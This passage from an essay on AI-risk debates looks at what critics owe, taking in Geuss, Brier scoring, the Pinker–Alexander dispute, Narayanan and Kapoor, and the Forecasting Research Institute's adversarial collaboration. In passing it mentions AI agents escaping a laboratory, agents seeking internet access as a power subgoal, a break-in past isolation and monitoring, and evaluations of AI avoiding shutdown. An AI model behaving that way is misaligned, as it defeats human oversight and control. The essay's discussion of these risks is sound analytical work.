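In Geuss's account, full criticism gives reasons for a judgment. Criticism is constructive in a weaker sense if the critic can also say concretely what would have to be different for the criticism no longer to apply, and in a stronger sense if the critic can tell the people responsible what steps to take. Criticism can be correct without being constructive in either sense. If Carlsmith had multiplied his six probabilities wrongly, anyone with a calculator could have pointed out the error. A researcher who finds a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring has done something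 useful even if she doesn't know how to fix it.

Geuss also worries about who decides what counts as constructive. He imagines telling the directors of the oil company BP that their policies waste resources and pollute the environment. The directors might answer that if they changed course, they would go bankrupt and Shell would take their place and do the same things. They would reject the criticism as unconstructive, because the only remedy might be a world without companies like BP. Geuss says the demand for constructive criticism can then shift the burden of proof onto the critic, who has to propose something the directors themselves consider reasonable.

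AI companies give nearly the same answer as his imaginary directors. A company told to stop building superintelligence may reply that a less careful rival would carry on. That may be true, but if a proposal is constructive only when a company can adopt it and stay in the race, no proposal to end the race can be constructive.

Requiring critics to offer an alternative can silence people who know less than the company does. A man who was refused a loan because of faulty software may be able to prove that the software got his income wrong, though he couldn't write a better program. Employees who resign in protest are in a similar position. Coxon's report of what his colleagues believed would have been worth hearing even if he had suggested no policy. People who warn about AI therefore have their own reasons not to demand an alternative from every critic.

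Geuss calls it generally laudable to remind people of the question "What is to be done?", but he thinks we can't settle in advance whether a critic should answer it. Much depends on whether the critic is attacking an argument or a policy. An argument can fail without anything taking its place, but a government that rejects one policy ends up with another, even if that is only the policy it already had. A legislator who votes against halting AI development has voted to let it continue, and she should be willing to defend that.

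For the same reason, it isn't enough to show that a policy will probably fail. A critic also has to compare it with the alternatives. Suppose a treaty to slow AI has only a 10 percent chance of preventing a disaster. If the next best policy has a 5 percent chance and costs as much, the treaty is the better choice.

Geuss cautions that whether one thing can replace another depends on the circumstances. Chopsticks can replace a fork for someone eating rice who knows how to use them, but they are no help with soup. Likewise, an outside audit can replace a halt only if auditors have enough skill and access to find the problem, and somebody will act on what they find.

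Another reason to ask for alternatives is that we can keep score. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a warner gives an 80 percent chance that AI agents will break into another company's computers next year, and a skeptic gives 20 percent. If it happens, the warner gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the skeptic gets 0.64, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed. A critic who says only that he finds the warner unconvincing gets no score and can never look wrong. The method can't be used on extinction itself, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. It works only for smaller events that would make extinction seem more or less likely.

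Geuss's weaker condition suggests asking less of critics. They could say what would satisfy them instead of offering a full theory or a probability. A skeptic might say that he would start to worry if agents could evade a well-run monitoring system that their developers had spent a year improving. Most outsiders could say that much, and doing so would make it harder for a critic to raise the standard every time something goes wrong.

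### What do warners propose?

People who warn about AI should have to answer the same questions. Their proposals range from a halt (Yudkowsky and Soares) to a slowdown (Amodei), and some warnings, like the May 2023 extinction statement, include no proposal.

Some critics think this variety shows that the movement has no strategy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* answered that more people are noticing what AI might do and will naturally respond in different ways. With so much uncertainty, he wasn't sure a single plan would be desirable. This is a reasonable defense of a movement, but each person who proposes a policy still has to defend that policy. He also noticed that the essay seemed to assume human-level AI is a long way off, which makes it easy to portray worried people as silly. Critics of catastrophe talk often rely on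 such a forecast without stating it. If they stated it, readers could judge it alongside the forecasts they criticize.

It is usually harder to get a warner to say what would change their mind. A simple rule of probability helps here. If we know what we would think after some event, and what we would think if it didn't happen, our estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each:

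estimate now = (chance of event × estimate if it happens) + (chance of no event × estimate if it doesn't)

Suppose someone who warns of catastrophe puts its chance at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that agents will escape from another laboratory next year, and an escape would raise her estimate to 26 percent. Then a year without an escape must lower it to 16 percent, because 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. If she says that each new incident makes her more worried but that a quiet year would not change her estimate, she is being inconsistent. A skeptic who treats every quiet year as reassuring but no incident as worrying makes the same mistake.

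Few people on either side have stated such numbers in advance. Michael Smith comes close by proposing that worried people reconsider if January 2028 feels like 2025, but two people could easily disagree about whether it does.

### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known quarrel over what critics owe began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. Alexander said Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back.

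Pinker refused six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he compares the challenge to a duel and says he would rather fire his pistol into the ground. He considers formal debates with an audience vote a "spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated subject to two sides and reward the best put-down. Like Alexander, he likes bets, but he thinks people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on who will persuade an audience.

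Shapira's podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* has a segment on whether Pinker owed his opponents a debate. Pinker had publicly called their views preposterous for years, so he owed them a reply to their best arguments, but it didn't have to be in a live debate. In writing, both sides could check their facts, and readers could compare what each had said. Private exchanges can also change minds. Richard Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, says an email discussion with Pinker helped shape his thinking about AI.

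In his answer to Pinker's letter, Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him in front of an audience, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

#### The argument about intelligence

Pinker's letter did contain arguments, one of which is that people who predict doom think of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't know more about the world than it has learned through observation and experiment.

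Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever philosophers say about the word. He also gave evidence that intelligence is partly a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Alexander cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80 percent of the differences between AI models' scores on varied tests. He also recalled a spoof paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship clearly is larger.

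This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless, but a weaker answer to the claim about knowledge. A model that does well on every test may still have to wait for a laboratory to grow cells or a factory to build its machines, and we can't tell from *g* how much that would slow it down. Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* in humans may have led people to put every species and machine on one scale too readily. But a system only has to be sufficiently better than its opponents to be dangerous. It doesn't have to know everything, and it could run experiments too.

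Pinker also argues that scenarios like the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, relaying a report by The Decoder. He is right that a machine could be highly intelligent and have no desires. But the usual argument for danger assumes only that power is a useful subgoal, as internet access was for OpenAI's agents.

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had raised a related objection, asking how an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet foolish enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding what people had asked for. But an AI could understand what people want and still pursue something else, as an embezzler does.

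#### Past forecasts and bad manners

Alexander also went through Pinker's past statements about AI. He says that in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker began to doubt that the models would get much more intelligent. In 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, Alexander predicted that later models would overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon. He wrote of their progress, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

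That last remark is about speed, so models could get much better without proving it wrong. But together these statements are a good reason to give less weight to Pinker's forecasts of AI's abilities. They do little to weaken his argument about goals, which doesn't depend on how clever the models are.

According to IT之家, Pinker admits he underestimated how capable large language models would become and didn't expect companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission probably matters more, because reckless releases are evidence that his earlier trust in safety culture was misplaced.

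Alexander's main complaint was about how Pinker treats people. On X he accused Pinker of making, or sharing others', claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room. Pinker apologized for any offense but said he had never called Alexander names such as "paranoid". He stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

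His distinction is right, but it covers only some of what Alexander listed. "Preposterous" describes an idea, but a remark about someone's sex or lifestyle is about the person and is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. A famous psychologist who shares an insult helps it spread, even if he didn't write it. Anyone could check whether Pinker did this often by counting his posts.

In an old essay, quoted in an online collection headed *Steven Pinker*, Alexander once told readers not to worry about whether to respect Pinker, but to treat him as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and judge the ideas one by one. For anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, that was better advice than Alexander's 2026 plan to make Pinker squirm on a stage. But someone who wants public discussion to be fair has better reason to complain about insults.

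#### Pinker's November reply

Pinker wrote a much longer answer in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the end of the world as "AI 2027" describes it. Alexander co-wrote this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then decides that people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and hunts down the survivors with drones.

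Pinker points out that the authors named 2027 as their most likely year when they published, and that it was about six weeks away when he wrote. He acknowledges that their median dates were later. That year was their date for the arrival of extremely capable AI. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing begins in mid-2030, so people still being alive at the end of 2027 would not test the scenario's ending, though a lack of extremely capable AI by then would count against its timetable.

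Such a detailed story is also very unlikely to come true exactly, as Hanania's rule about elaborate stories implies. Its authors can fairly say they wanted to show one way things might happen. Pinker does better to discuss Alexander's general estimate, and he notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in Hollis Robbins's (2026) *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice.

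The phrase is partly fair, because Alexander has no formula that produces 20 percent rather than 30. But Pinker compares Alexander's estimate with the odds that Marco Rubio will win the 2028 Republican nomination, and the comparison works only if the estimate means something. When Pinker calls most doom scenarios preposterous, he is also judging their probability, just without a number. He doesn't have to give a precise figure, but he could say whether he thinks the risk is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, since different policies would make sense in each case.

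Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously but thinks stories of doom do nothing to prevent them. He recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and international agreements to slow AI down. Robbins concludes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

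Pinker and Alexander still disagree about whether to slow AI down, and Pinker's proposal for independent oversight doesn't settle the question. Independent oversight could mean an auditor the company picks or an inspector with the power to stop a training run. If Pinker wants inspectors with that power, he has accepted that somebody may slow AI down when the tests go badly. If he doesn't, he should say what happens after a company fails an inspection. Alexander should also explain how to catch countries that cheat on an agreement to slow down.

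### When critics do supply an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable for policy, set out their own view in an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will meet similar delays, because companies have to turn new methods into products that people learn to use and regulators allow. This may take especially long in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

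Narayanan and Kapoor also propose a policy, which they call resilience. Governments should help society withstand misuse and accidents instead of trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. For example, defenders can use AI to find security flaws before attackers do, and companies can limit their AI systems' permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict limits on who may have advanced AI because they think such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies.

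Their alternative is useful because people can test parts of it without waiting for a catastrophe. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and their view would lose support if it did. The Hugging Face break-in is another partial test. The defenses they favor, such as isolation and monitoring, failed there, although they could reply that OpenAI had built them badly and could improve them. Their account is also weaker against dangers that don't depend on customers adopting AI. A hospital may take twenty years to adopt an AI system, but a swarm of agents inside a laboratory can do damage before anyone has bought it.

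Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with members of the "AI 2027" team. Both groups thought AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI" (roughly, AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can). They agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the next few years. They accepted that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more openness from developers. They also thought it would be bad for a company to automate AI research in secret and set off an intelligence explosion.

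The list made their dispute clearer. Neither side had to give up its forecast, because much of the agreement was conditional. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might come and how quickly it could affect the world, but both questions are easier to investigate than whether the other side is paranoid. Each side had also published a long account of the future, so they could compare the two and find where they differed. They couldn't have done this if Narayanan and Kapoor had only said that they weren't convinced.

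The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a more systematic approach called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2023, it recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute published the results in March 2024, and the table shows each group's median estimate of that risk.

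| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group lowered its estimate a little, but it was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks people would agree if they just listened to each other, although we can't tell from 22 people chosen for their views how most people would respond.

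The search for questions produced better results, although the questions it found would do little to narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. This seems to be because both groups expected much the same things to happen before 2030, so events in that period could do little to show which group was right.

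The skeptics and the worried experts disagreed more about later decades. The skeptics expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive and people to have more time to respond. Each group also put the burden of proof on the other, and new facts about AI don't settle where it belongs. Skeptics tended to think that a prediction as extraordinary as human extinction needs very strong evidence, while the worried experts thought that creating something more intelligent than ourselves was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

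The gap almost disappeared when the institute widened the question to the chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried experts gave a median of 40 percent and the skeptics gave 30. A person can therefore put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in a thousand and still see a serious risk that AI will eventually turn out badly. That person has little reason to support an emergency halt but plenty of reason to want the slower work on oversight and alignment to continue.
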